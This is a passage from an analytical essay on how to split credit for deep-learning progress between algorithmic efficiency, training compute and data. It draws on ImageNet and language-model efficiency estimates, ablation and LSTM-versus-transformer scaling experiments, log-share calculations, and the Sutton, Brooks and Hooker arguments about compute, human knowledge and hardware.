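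Epoch AI's newest estimate, from February 2026, is higher still. Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* was an efficiency gain of about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. It includes post-training, the later stages in which developers train a finished text predictor on particular tasks. Ho doubted that algorithms in the ordinary sense could produce so large a gain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient, though the two designs are fairly similar. He thought that better training data explained much of the difference. For example, a smaller model can learn from text that a larger one has written, but this saves compute only if the larger model's training is not counted.

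Other recent figures are even further apart, partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), concerns how fast the lowest cost of matching a given capability falls. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held the data and model size fixed and found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year.

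### What carries over to the 2010s

Converted to yearly factors, the main estimates are:

| Models | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks retrained to AlexNet's accuracy | 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| ImageNet networks, fitted equation | 2012 to early 2020s | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Language models, fitted equation | 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.4× to 130× |
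| Language models on many benchmarks | mainly 2023 to 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Leading language models, Epoch AI's best guess | around 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The estimates rise over the years, but the task and method also change from row to row, so the rise may not be an acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested for an acceleration within their own data by comparing the rate of progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. The difference was large only when they split the data at the start of 2017, and they did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration. They had few models from before 2017, and when they left out the transformers, the interval became so wide that it included zero progress.

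Only the ImageNet estimates and the early language model comparisons bear on the years of the compute ramp. Applying the 10-fold rate to 2012 would greatly overstate algorithmic progress, since the 25-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured took six years. Even the popular figures of eight or nine months mix the 2010s with the early 2020s. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still pools both figures to set a baseline for forecasts.

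Regressions on published models offer little direct evidence about an overhang, because the overhang account depends on what the methods of 2012 would have achieved with much more compute, and researchers rarely publish results for old methods at new scales. Better algorithms and larger budgets arrived together, as Ho and colleagues acknowledged, so the data contain few cases in which one changed without the other. The main equations fill in the missing cases by assuming that a new method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. If the transformer, say, saves little compute in a small model and a great deal in a large one, some of the progress that the regressions attribute to algorithms is due equally to the hardware that made large models possible.

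Experiments can test that assumption by training old and new methods side by side. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and the innovations they tested in small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

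## Experiments that compare old and new methods

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network with 9,760 weights to read handwritten digits from American zip codes, using 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022 and then replaced its methods one at a time with modern ones, keeping its size almost unchanged. Training the original took three days on a workstation of the time, while training the copy took about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. He believed the original images were lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. His copy only roughly matched the original, misreading 82 of 2,007 test digits where the original had misread 102.

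| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the images | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss function | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of each image by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, with a simpler formula for each unit's output | 80 | 32 |

With a modern loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, the network fit its training images perfectly but did slightly worse on the test. More than half of the total improvement came from shifting the images, which had also helped the Lugano group most on CIFAR-10. Shifting required more passes through the training images, though Karpathy found that extra passes alone did little for the 1989 version. Altogether, the new methods removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes but took almost four times as long to train, which would have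 meant almost twelve days instead of three on the 1989 workstation.

Karpathy also trained on 50,000 images instead of 7,291, and the 1989 methods then made 54 mistakes and the modern ones 24. He noted correctly that this improvement did not slow the finished network, but it took much more computation in training. The 1989 methods went through the larger set 100 times, for about 5 million image presentations, compared with 168,000 in the original run. That is 30 times the work, and would have taken about three months on the old workstation.

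After this, Karpathy ran out of ideas that needed little extra compute. A transformer of the same size did worse than the old design, and many other modern techniques only help much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

Most of the methods on Karpathy's list were available by 2012. AlexNet used dropout, shifted images and the simpler ReLU activation function, and only AdamW was still to come. This suggests that further advances in methods would have improved small networks little after 2012, while more hardware let researchers use the existing methods on networks large enough to need them. But digit recognition is an easy task with few errors left to remove, and Karpathy knew in advance which inventions had worked.

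### AlexNet with parts removed

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one component to measure what it contributes. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported a few ablations of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Most of the effects were small compared with the network's 11-point margin of victory.

AlexNet used a simple output formula called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A four-layer test network with ReLU reached 25 per cent training error on CIFAR-10 six times faster than the same network with tanh, an older and more complex formula. If the ratio had been the same on ImageNet, AlexNet's training run of five to six days would have taken about a month with tanh.

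Removing any one of the middle layers reduced top-1 (first-guess) accuracy by about 2 percentage points. A network with half as many filters per layer, small enough for one GPU, had 1.7 points more top-1 error and 1.2 points more top-5 error. A researcher with one GPU instead of two would therefore have lost a little accuracy but still won easily.

The effects of dropout and altered images are harder to quantify. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network memorised its training images. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained on random crops and mirror images, up to 2,048 versions of each photograph according to Dive into Deep Learning. They wrote that without these they would have had to use a much smaller network. Randomly changing the colours cut the top-1 error by more than one percentage point.

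In 2012, extra hardware was useful only with certain methods. Without dropout and data augmentation, a second GPU would have allowed a larger network, but that network would mostly have memorised its training data. Dropout also doubled the number of training steps, which would have been painfully slow without the hardware. The ablations don't show whether the methods or the hardware mattered more, because each one starts from the finished design and changes a single part.

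### Components that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for language models. They suspected that the value of a new method depends on the size of the training run, so they replaced the usual compute-equivalent gain, a single number, with a function f(C). For a model trained with an old method on C FLOP, f(C) is the factor by which the new method could cut the compute and still match that model. If f(10¹⁸) = 20, the new method needs only 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to match the old one at 10¹⁸. An improvement is scale-invariant if f is the same at every C, as the regressions on published models assume, and scale-dependent if f grows with C.

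The old method was the LSTM, which researchers could have used in 2012. An LSTM is a recurrent network that keeps a list of numbers as a running memory. At each token, learned "gates" set how much of the memory to erase, what to add and what to pass on. Anything the network retains from earlier text has to fit into that list. A transformer can access the earlier tokens directly. For each token, it calculates how relevant every previous one is and mixes in information accordingly, a step called attention. It can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time.

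The team first tested components one at a time on a transformer with 3.6 million weights, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Rescaling the network's signals before each layer instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, a newer optimiser, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. A newer way of marking word positions gave a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function gave 1.17, and different schedules for the size of the weight adjustments gave less than 1.05.

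The experiments also tested the changes in combination. If the separate gains multiplied, a "Retro" transformer, with four components put back to their 2017 versions, would have been 3.55 times less efficient than the modern one, but it was 1.33 times less efficient. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, while the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

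Gundlach and colleagues compare testing an old method in a modern system to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run far worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car no longer suits it, so the swap makes the modern engine look more important than it was. The same warning applies to AlexNet's ablations and to any history of the 2010s that multiplies the gains claimed in successive papers.

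Based on this part of the study, a researcher in 2012 who knew all of these inventions, but whose compute limited them to models of this size, would have gained only about a factor of eight, mostly from the transformer.

### The transformer's lead grows with scale

The picture changes with larger models. The team trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to about 20 million, all on the same web text, and tuned the size of the weight adjustments separately for each design. They then fitted a scaling law to the best results of each. They put the floor that no model can get below at a loss of 1.9, so the curves describe only the loss above it:

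Modern transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. If the transformer reaches the same loss with f times less compute, setting the two losses equal gives a lead f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's lead. In the experiments the lead grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolating the curves gives a 77-fold lead for the largest training runs of 2017 and a 352-fold lead at 2023 budgets. The Retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the inventions after 2017 hardly changed how fast the loss falls with compute.

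Gundlach and colleagues calculated a second scale-dependent improvement instead of measuring it. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for more weights and relatively little for more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found in their Chinchilla work that weights and text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla law was correct and derived a formula for the compute that developers waste by following Kaplan. The waste is almost zero at 10¹⁹ FLOP and about sevenfold at 10²³. It stays below 1.5-fold between AlexNet's training compute and 500 times that amount, so the correction would have helped developers very little in the early 2010s.

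The combined extrapolated gain from the LSTM to the methods of 2023 is 3,360-fold, which covers a good part of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated statistically. Because the gains multiply, the team divided the credit on a logarithmic scale, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it. The rest comes from a 1.33-fold gain from the smaller components and a twofold gain from mixture of experts (networks built from specialised sub-networks). The team took the twofold figure from published comparisons.

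Measured against an LSTM, methods seem to improve every year even if nobody invents anything, because the transformer's steeper curve gives it a larger advantage in each larger training run. The mixture-of-experts design gives the same twofold gain over an ordinary transformer at every size, so the yearly rate of progress on that comparison is zero. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version of the study to show how much the result depends on growing compute. That version found a 21,400-fold gain at 2025 budgets, but the same inventions gave a 155-fold gain with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

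### How far to trust the extrapolation

The study's weak point is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who finds the scale-dependence argument fairly persuasive, objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". In the revised study's test of this, the total gain falls to 485-fold if the true gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller than measured, and rises to 35,860-fold if it is 25 per cent larger, assuming the curves still agree with the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The first version had put the gain by 2023 at 6,930-fold, twice the present figure. In every case most of the gain comes from the same two changes, so that conclusion is safer than any of the totals.

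Later work traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. Gundlach and colleagues fit their curves to models that are even smaller by modern standards, so an exponent measured on them could be wrong in the same way.

Their LSTM may also be undertuned. Years of work have gone into finding good settings for large transformers and almost none into large LSTMs. The team began with settings from 2017, when LSTMs were the best language models, and found that switching off dropout lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On their own fitted curve, that change is worth about as much as an eightfold increase in compute:

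((6.5 − 1.9) ÷ (5.9 − 1.9))^(1/0.067) ≈ 8

One setting therefore made as much difference as the transformer's entire measured lead at small scale. Another, undiscovered setting could remove much of that lead, and it would also change the slope if it mattered more in larger models. Earlier studies also reached different results about the slope. Work on speech found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, while work on translation found little difference between pure transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids.

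Other limits push the opposite way. All the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which gives a transformer few earlier tokens to use. Forethought also argues that the gain from mixture of experts depends on scale, citing studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, well above the constant twofold gain counted in the total. The two figures are inconsistent, but the gain grew with compute within each study. If that is right, even more of the progress depended on larger training runs.

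The experiments don't measure the effect of better data, because every model trained on the same text. They also count FLOP rather than running time, so they don't capture the transformer's ability to use many chips efficiently at once.

With these reservations, the fitted curves allow a rough comparison for 2012. The table gives the loss they predict at AlexNet's compute (about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP) and at 500 times that, about what the parallel methods of 2013 could have handled.

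| Predicted loss | AlexNet's compute | 500 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.49 | 3.61 |
| Modern transformer | 3.85 | 2.99 |

With 500 times the hardware, the old method would have lowered the loss by 0.88. The transformer would have lowered it by 0.64 with no extra hardware, and the two together would have lowered it by 1.50, almost exactly the sum. Measured in FLOP, the transformer's advantage grows from about 20-fold at the lower compute level to about 120-fold at the higher one. It lowers the loss by about the same amount at both levels, but that amount corresponds to a larger compute saving at the higher level because further reductions in loss require more and more compute. The transformer therefore mattered more at scale in terms of compute saved, but about equally in terms of loss.

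This is the closest thing to a measurement of the overhang for text, and it supports the view that old methods had a lot to gain from hardware that people could already buy. It also makes assumptions that favour the LSTM. The top right cell assumes far more compute than the team used to train any LSTM, and an LSTM would have been difficult to spread over dozens of cards because it reads one token at a time. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of that size also needs about 29 billion tokens of text, while OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages from 2019, had about 9 billion.

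### A second set of experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already sorted inventions into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. They estimated the transformer's gain from its original paper, which lists the training compute of rival translation systems. The smaller transformer matched or beat a system that used 23 times as much compute, and the larger one did about as well as a system that used 52 times as much. Their estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain is a little below the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 2017 and far above the 8-fold gain they measured in small models. The comparison is loose because different laboratories built and tuned the systems, but it uses full-sized models of the time and needs no extrapolation. It therefore gives some independent support to the claim that the transformer's lead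 was already large by 2017.

Their own experiments are less convincing. They trained scaled-down copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, for 50,000 steps each and counted how many steps each variant needed to reach the unmodified model's final loss. A gain above 1 means the variant needed fewer steps than the unmodified model.

| Component added | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
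|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary word positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two rows are the inventions they classed as compute-dependent, which save work by simplifying attention. Both hurt the smaller model and roughly broke even in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues read this as confirmation, but neither row reports a clear gain at either size, and two sizes a factor of two apart are weak evidence of a trend over many orders of magnitude. The table is also inconsistent, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified version in the larger model (3.42 against 3.54), which by their definition means a gain above 1.

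The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent components fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. The decline may be an effect of stopping training early, since a full run would take about 600,000 steps and these components may mainly speed up the beginning. If the decline were real, these inventions would help small models most, a kind of scale dependence that neither group allows for. Together, the three components gave nearly the product of their separate gains, unlike those Gundlach and colleagues tested.

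FlashAttention leaves the number of FLOP unchanged but computes attention in blocks that fit the GPU's fast memory, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Accounts that count only FLOP leave out this speedup, and they would also miss similar gains from the first fast GPU code for neural networks. For a researcher in 2012 with a fixed number of cards, such code had the same effect as adding more. The normalisation idea needed no large machine either, so someone with AlexNet's two cards could have used it too, for a gain of less than a factor of two.

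### Better data

All of these comparisons hold the text fixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay from September 2026, Patel and Han varied the text too. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text, then trained the combinations from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered web pages much more carefully. Loss on one text is a poor measure of models trained on another, so they scored every model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

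At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. A simple sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, which Patel and Han took as a sign that the two kinds of progress hardly depend on each other. If the compute savings multiplied, the total would be 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a shortfall of similar size among components.

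The yearly figure is about half the threefold that Ho and colleagues estimated, and the small scale is a likely reason. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less in large models, which have room for mediocre text. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps at small compute budgets and even hurts at very large ones, so the size of the data advantage is uncertain for today's largest models. The study's scale of 10¹⁹ FLOP is about right for models that anyone could have trained in 2012, since it is only 20 times AlexNet's compute. But the study starts from the text and transformer recipe of 2019, so it describes what happened after the compute ramp, and it tests language models on quiz questions, a very different task from classifying photographs.

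Epoch AI treats data quality and scale dependence as competing explanations for fast progress that may both be partly right. Its best evidence for data quality is that capabilities kept improving in the year to early 2026 although training compute grew little. An advantage that comes only from larger runs can't explain that improvement. The same argument doesn't apply to the 2010s, when compute grew enormously.

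Patel and Han warn against concluding that recipes were unimportant. They think work on models mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable, because long runs on many chips tend to break down. Weight updates can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, and memory can run out. Experiments that measure FLOP saved in a small model will mostly miss this benefit. Their view is consistent with what Krizhevsky and colleagues reported about dropout and altered images, and with the 2013 Stanford network that got worse when it was made six times larger. A laboratory in 2012 with 500 times AlexNet's compute and only the methods of the day might have fallen well short of the loss in the top right cell, because the fitted curve assumes that the problems of training at that size are already solved.

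## Whether the two contributions can be separated

The transformer's lead over older networks seems to grow with the size of the training run. This complicates dividing credit between algorithms and compute, because the usual method assumes a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

### One equation and its remainder

Most attempts at the division start from a simple model:

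C = A × T

T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and C is capability, measured as the compute a fixed older method would need to do equally well. (In the scaling laws above, C stood for compute.) Researchers can estimate T from published details and C from test results, but they cannot measure A directly, so they calculate it as C ÷ T. A therefore includes everything that compute does not explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this to the way economists measure productivity. Economists estimate how much of a country's growth comes from extra machines and workers and credit the rest to better technology, although the rest also includes anything the calculation left out. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to calling the remainder "algorithmic progress" because he thinks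 better training data accounts for most of it.

Because A and T multiply, their logarithms add, which gives each a share of the total:

algorithms' share = log(growth in A) ÷ [log(growth in A) + log(growth in T)]

For the 44-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet and the 300,000-fold rise in compute, efficiency's share of the combined growth, measured in base-10 logarithms, is 1.64 ÷ (1.64 + 5.48), or 23 per cent. This share is the same whichever factor came first, whereas in the ImageNet example above each factor added more if it came first.

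| Gain from algorithms | Growth in compute | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| 25-fold (ImageNet networks at AlexNet's accuracy, to 2018) | 300,000-fold | 20% |
| 44-fold (the same, to 2019) | 300,000-fold | 23% |
| 3,360-fold (from the LSTM to the methods of 2023, extrapolated) | 10-million-fold | 34% |
| 22,000-fold (language models, fitted equation) | 10-million-fold | 38% |

Gundlach and colleagues use the ten-million-fold figure for the growth of compute in language models from 2012 to 2023. If compute grew a million-fold, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the last share would be 42 per cent.

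Compute's share is more than half in every row. The shares vary less than the estimates behind them because logarithms compress large differences. In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity test, the totals range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the algorithms' share ranges only from 28 to 39 per cent.

### Why the share moves

The rows differ partly because they cover different dates. The 300,000-fold rise in compute was complete by late 2017, and the record then barely moved until 2020, so counting two more years of better algorithms raises the algorithms' share without adding any compute. The choice of systems also matters. If T is the compute of well-known systems in general, which doubled every 5.7 months, it grew only about 27,000-fold over the seven years to 2019, and the algorithms' share rises from 23 to 27 per cent.

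The choice of starting point has a larger effect. The ImageNet figures leave out whatever first made AlexNet's accuracy possible. If that contributed the further factor of 100 that Hernandez and Brown suggested for such achievements, their 25-fold gain becomes 2,500-fold and the algorithmic share rises from 20 to 38 per cent.

Even with the same models and dates, the share of progress credited to algorithms depends on which older method serves as the reference. For mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows at the usual rate for notable models, about 4.1-fold a year, Gundlach and colleagues calculate an efficiency gain of about 63 per cent a year over an LSTM. The algorithmic share is then about 26 per cent, compared with zero when the reference is an ordinary transformer.

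Much of the disagreement over "hardware" also comes from using the word for both cheaper GPUs and total compute. Of the growth in compute up to AlphaGo Zero, cheaper GPUs account for a factor of about 4.2, and spending and other factors for about 71,000. When algorithms are included, cheaper GPUs account for 9 per cent of the total, algorithms for 20 per cent, and spending and other factors for 71 per cent. Algorithms therefore contributed more than twice as much as cheaper GPUs but about a quarter as much as compute, so two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether "hardware" contributed more than algorithms.

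Studies of older fields usually compared gains from algorithms only with gains from better chips. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which covered chess, Go and several kinds of optimisation and found gains from algorithms roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. In the production planning problem on the LessWrong wiki, algorithms account for 61 per cent of the gain. These figures do not show that algorithms mattered less in deep learning than elsewhere, because deep learning also grew through higher spending, which the other comparisons mostly left out.

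### When an algorithm needs scale to pay off

All these calculations assume that A and T work independently. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might affect the economy, uses the same framework. According to its documentation, this framework reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses differences between scales. Cunningham and colleagues think the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues prove the equation wrong. The experiments trained LSTMs only with small amounts of compute, so they don't prove this, but the measured lead over LSTMs did grow with compute.

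Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The function min(A, T) means the smaller of the two, so a better algorithm helps only while there is enough compute to use it. The reverse is just as easy to write. If C = min(A, T) × A, extra compute helps only while the algorithms are good enough to use it. Suppose that A and T both start at 10 and both grow 100-fold over a decade. The three equations then give these values of C:

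| | A × T | min(A, T) × T | min(A, T) × A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the decade | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only compute grows | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Only algorithms improve | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Both, as happened | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Algorithms' share, averaged over the two orders | 50% | 25% | 75% |

The first and fourth rows alone are not enough to tell the equations apart, because dividing C by T gives a 100-fold gain in A, and so a share of 50 per cent, whichever equation is true. Real history resembles those two rows, because algorithms and budgets grew together. The claim of an overhang in 2012 concerns the second row, where compute grows and the methods stay the same, so a log share calculated from what happened cannot settle whether the claim is true.

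Some evidence bears on the middle rows, and it rules out both extremes. By 2019 a network could match AlexNet with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1/44 of the compute originally used, so better algorithms helped image recognition without any growth in scale. In language models the gain at that scale was smaller. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law alone would have provided. Their LSTMs kept improving as compute grew, as an overhang requires, but the network the Stanford group trained on unlabelled data in 2013 got worse when they made it six times larger. How much old methods gain from extra compute seems to vary with the task and the method, so there may be no single answer for the whole field.

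### Each factor contains some of the other

Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that researchers developed algorithms suited to large training runs because compute was growing. Had budgets stayed flat, researchers might have put the same effort into getting more out of small runs, as university laboratories do to some extent now. If so, a history with the decade's algorithms but without its compute could not have happened, because researchers would have invented different algorithms.

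Their argument also explains why there is no stock of excellent designs that only need bigger machines. People who are short of compute have little incentive to look for such designs and no way to check them. This is plausible as a general rule, but convolutional networks are a counterexample. LeCun had them recognizing digits in 1989, more than two decades before anyone had the compute and data to show how well they worked on photographs.

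Compute also helps researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. T normally includes only the final run, so anything learned from the experiments is counted in A. Krizhevsky's year of adjusting and retraining AlexNet is a small example of this.

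Josephson goes further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, arguing that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than their rivals in small tests but better in large ones, so a laboratory with little compute would discard them. The transformer does not fit this pattern well. Its first published version took only about 15 times AlexNet's training compute, and it matched translation systems trained with many times more compute than it used. That figure excludes failed attempts, and nobody has published how much compute those took.

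Ideas get counted in T in the same way. A program that keeps a GPU busier performs more operations for the same money, which the equation counts as more compute. It also counts the gains from methods for dividing a network among many chips, which OpenAI thought drove much of the growth. In one public competition, the cost of training a network to the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown attribute part of this 184-fold fall to newer chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware. Over four years, the number of FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold.

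More funding also raised both compute and algorithmic efficiency. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown think this was probably important for sustaining algorithmic progress. Some of the gain attributed to algorithms in the equation came from spending more on staff.

### Sutton, Brooks and Hooker

The best-known argument for compute is Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of growing computation win in the end. Sutton argued that researchers tend to plan as if their compute were fixed, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first but holds them back when far more compute becomes available within a few years. His examples include chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world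 champion in 1997, Go, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He also wrote that computer vision researchers had discarded hand-designed features in favour of networks that use little more than convolution.

Sutton thought algorithms mattered. He claimed that the best ones, such as search and learning, are those that keep improving as compute grows, which is close to C = min(A, T) × T. He also conceded, in his account of speech recognition, that compute helps only when someone finds a means "to put it to good use".

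His explanation fits the years before 2012 better than those after. He attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computation, which over two decades had made networks like LeCun's far cheaper to train. After AlexNet, most of the growth in compute came from companies choosing to spend more, which Moore's law did not guarantee.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolution is itself human knowledge, because engineers use it to build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He added that people still design the network and the training procedure, and that they also put knowledge in by collecting and labelling millions of images. In his view, Sutton had only moved the human work to where it was easier to overlook,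 and a fair comparison would count all the human work as well as the computation.

AlexNet fits Brooks's argument well because it used convolution, randomly cropped images, dropout and a labelled dataset that took two years to build. His argument does not explain the timing, because convolution had been available since the 1980s. It better explains why AlexNet could succeed on two gaming cards. Brooks also expected the cost of compute and the slowing of Moore's law to make Sutton's approach impractical, but this has not happened in the seven years since.

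Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* is about the kind of hardware more than the amount. Hooker argues that an idea can beat a better one because it suits the available chips and software. Ordinary processors were a poor fit for neural networks because data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Most of the special machines built for AI in the 1980s and early 1990s suited programs that reasoned with logical rules, as did the programming languages that AI students had to learn. Graphics cards later turned out to suit neural networks, though they were designed for other purposes.

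Hooker's essay overstates the contrast when it compares Google's 16,000 processor cores with a later system of only four GPUs. The Stanford team described twelve GPUs in three machines, though the general point still holds. Hooker's example from after the ramp is the capsule network, which was designed to fix some weaknesses of convolution. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs.

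The hardware lottery may also have favored the transformer, which can process all the words of a passage at once and so runs efficiently on GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues counted FLOP rather than hours, so that advantage does not directly explain the lead they measured. It may have contributed indirectly, because researchers have spent years tuning transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs.

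After 2012, deep learning also influenced hardware design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can shape hardware, and that new tools usually follow the methods already in favour. Google's TPU is a clear example, since engineers designed it for neural networks after the networks had proved successful. Hooker's hardware lottery therefore describes the arrival of GPUs better than the hardware of the late 2010s.

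### Ideas and data

Others think ideas were the scarce input. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), the AlexNet co-author calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. These labels do not match the growth of compute, because the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold in the first five years of his age of research, much faster than in his age of scaling. The labels may describe what researchers thought they were doing. Most researchers in the 2010s were looking for better networks and used more compute along the way, while after 2020 the laboratories made scaling their explicit goal.

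The case for data rests on ImageNet, without which AlexNet would have had little to learn from, and on recent work with language models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han measured savings of 12.0-fold from better text and 3.7-fold from better recipes, so data accounts for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For images, the case is strong for 2012 but weak for the next few years, when the error fell by more than two thirds even though researchers kept using the same 1.2 million photographs.

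### A 2012 without GPUs

None of these writers said what would have happened if one ingredient had been missing, but their arguments imply different answers. On Sutton's account, a lack of GPUs in 2012 would have delayed neural networks until ordinary processors caught up. AlexNet's two cards were roughly 16 times faster than a good processor, so with processor speed doubling every two years, the delay would have been about eight years. On Hooker's account, the field might have stayed with other methods and taken the failure of neural networks as proof that they did not work. Someone who thinks ideas or data were the bottleneck would expect a weaker AlexNet at about the same time.

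The last answer looks the most likely for a single result. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for ImageNet predicts that a network with AlexNet's methods and a sixteenth of its compute would have classified 53 per cent of the images correctly on its first guess, instead of 61 per cent. If the top-5 error had risen in proportion, it would have been about 22 per cent, still below the runner-up's 26.2 per cent. The estimate is rough because AlexNet is already at the low end of the data used to fit the equation.

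A group with enough money could also have used many ordinary machines instead of GPUs. Google was training a much larger network on 1,000 such machines that same summer, which counts against the idea that neural networks would have disappeared. Mainly small groups would have been held back. Krizhevsky, who worked in his bedroom, tuned his network by training it repeatedly for a year. The same runs would have taken sixteen years on one ordinary processor, so he would have needed a roomful of computers. The discovery would have had to come from a company, but in 2012 the companies with enough machines were not entering neural networks in the contest.

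### A 2012 without the new techniques

Sutton's argument implies that if researchers had had GPUs and ImageNet but not ReLU or dropout, more compute and data would soon have made up for the missing techniques. If ideas were the bottleneck, researchers would instead have used the GPUs to train large networks that memorised their training examples.

Each answer is right about one of the two techniques. Without ReLU, a researcher could have used about six times as much compute or waited a month instead of six days. More compute could not have replaced dropout, because training longer on the same photographs only makes memorising worse, but more photographs could have. Gundlach and colleagues found that their LSTMs did better without dropout, since they had so much text that memorising was hardly a problem. The full ImageNet collection already held 15 million labelled images in 2011, about twelve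 times as many as the contest used, but each pass through it would have taken twelve times the compute.

Techniques that seem indispensable often have substitutes. Hernandez and Brown could not get ShuffleNet, a later network, to learn without batch normalization, but they suspected that carefully chosen starting weights would have fixed this. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train a transformer with plain gradient descent on large batches, but other researchers have since nearly closed the gap with the right settings. Finding such settings takes many trial runs, so compute can substitute for a missing technique if someone pays for the search.

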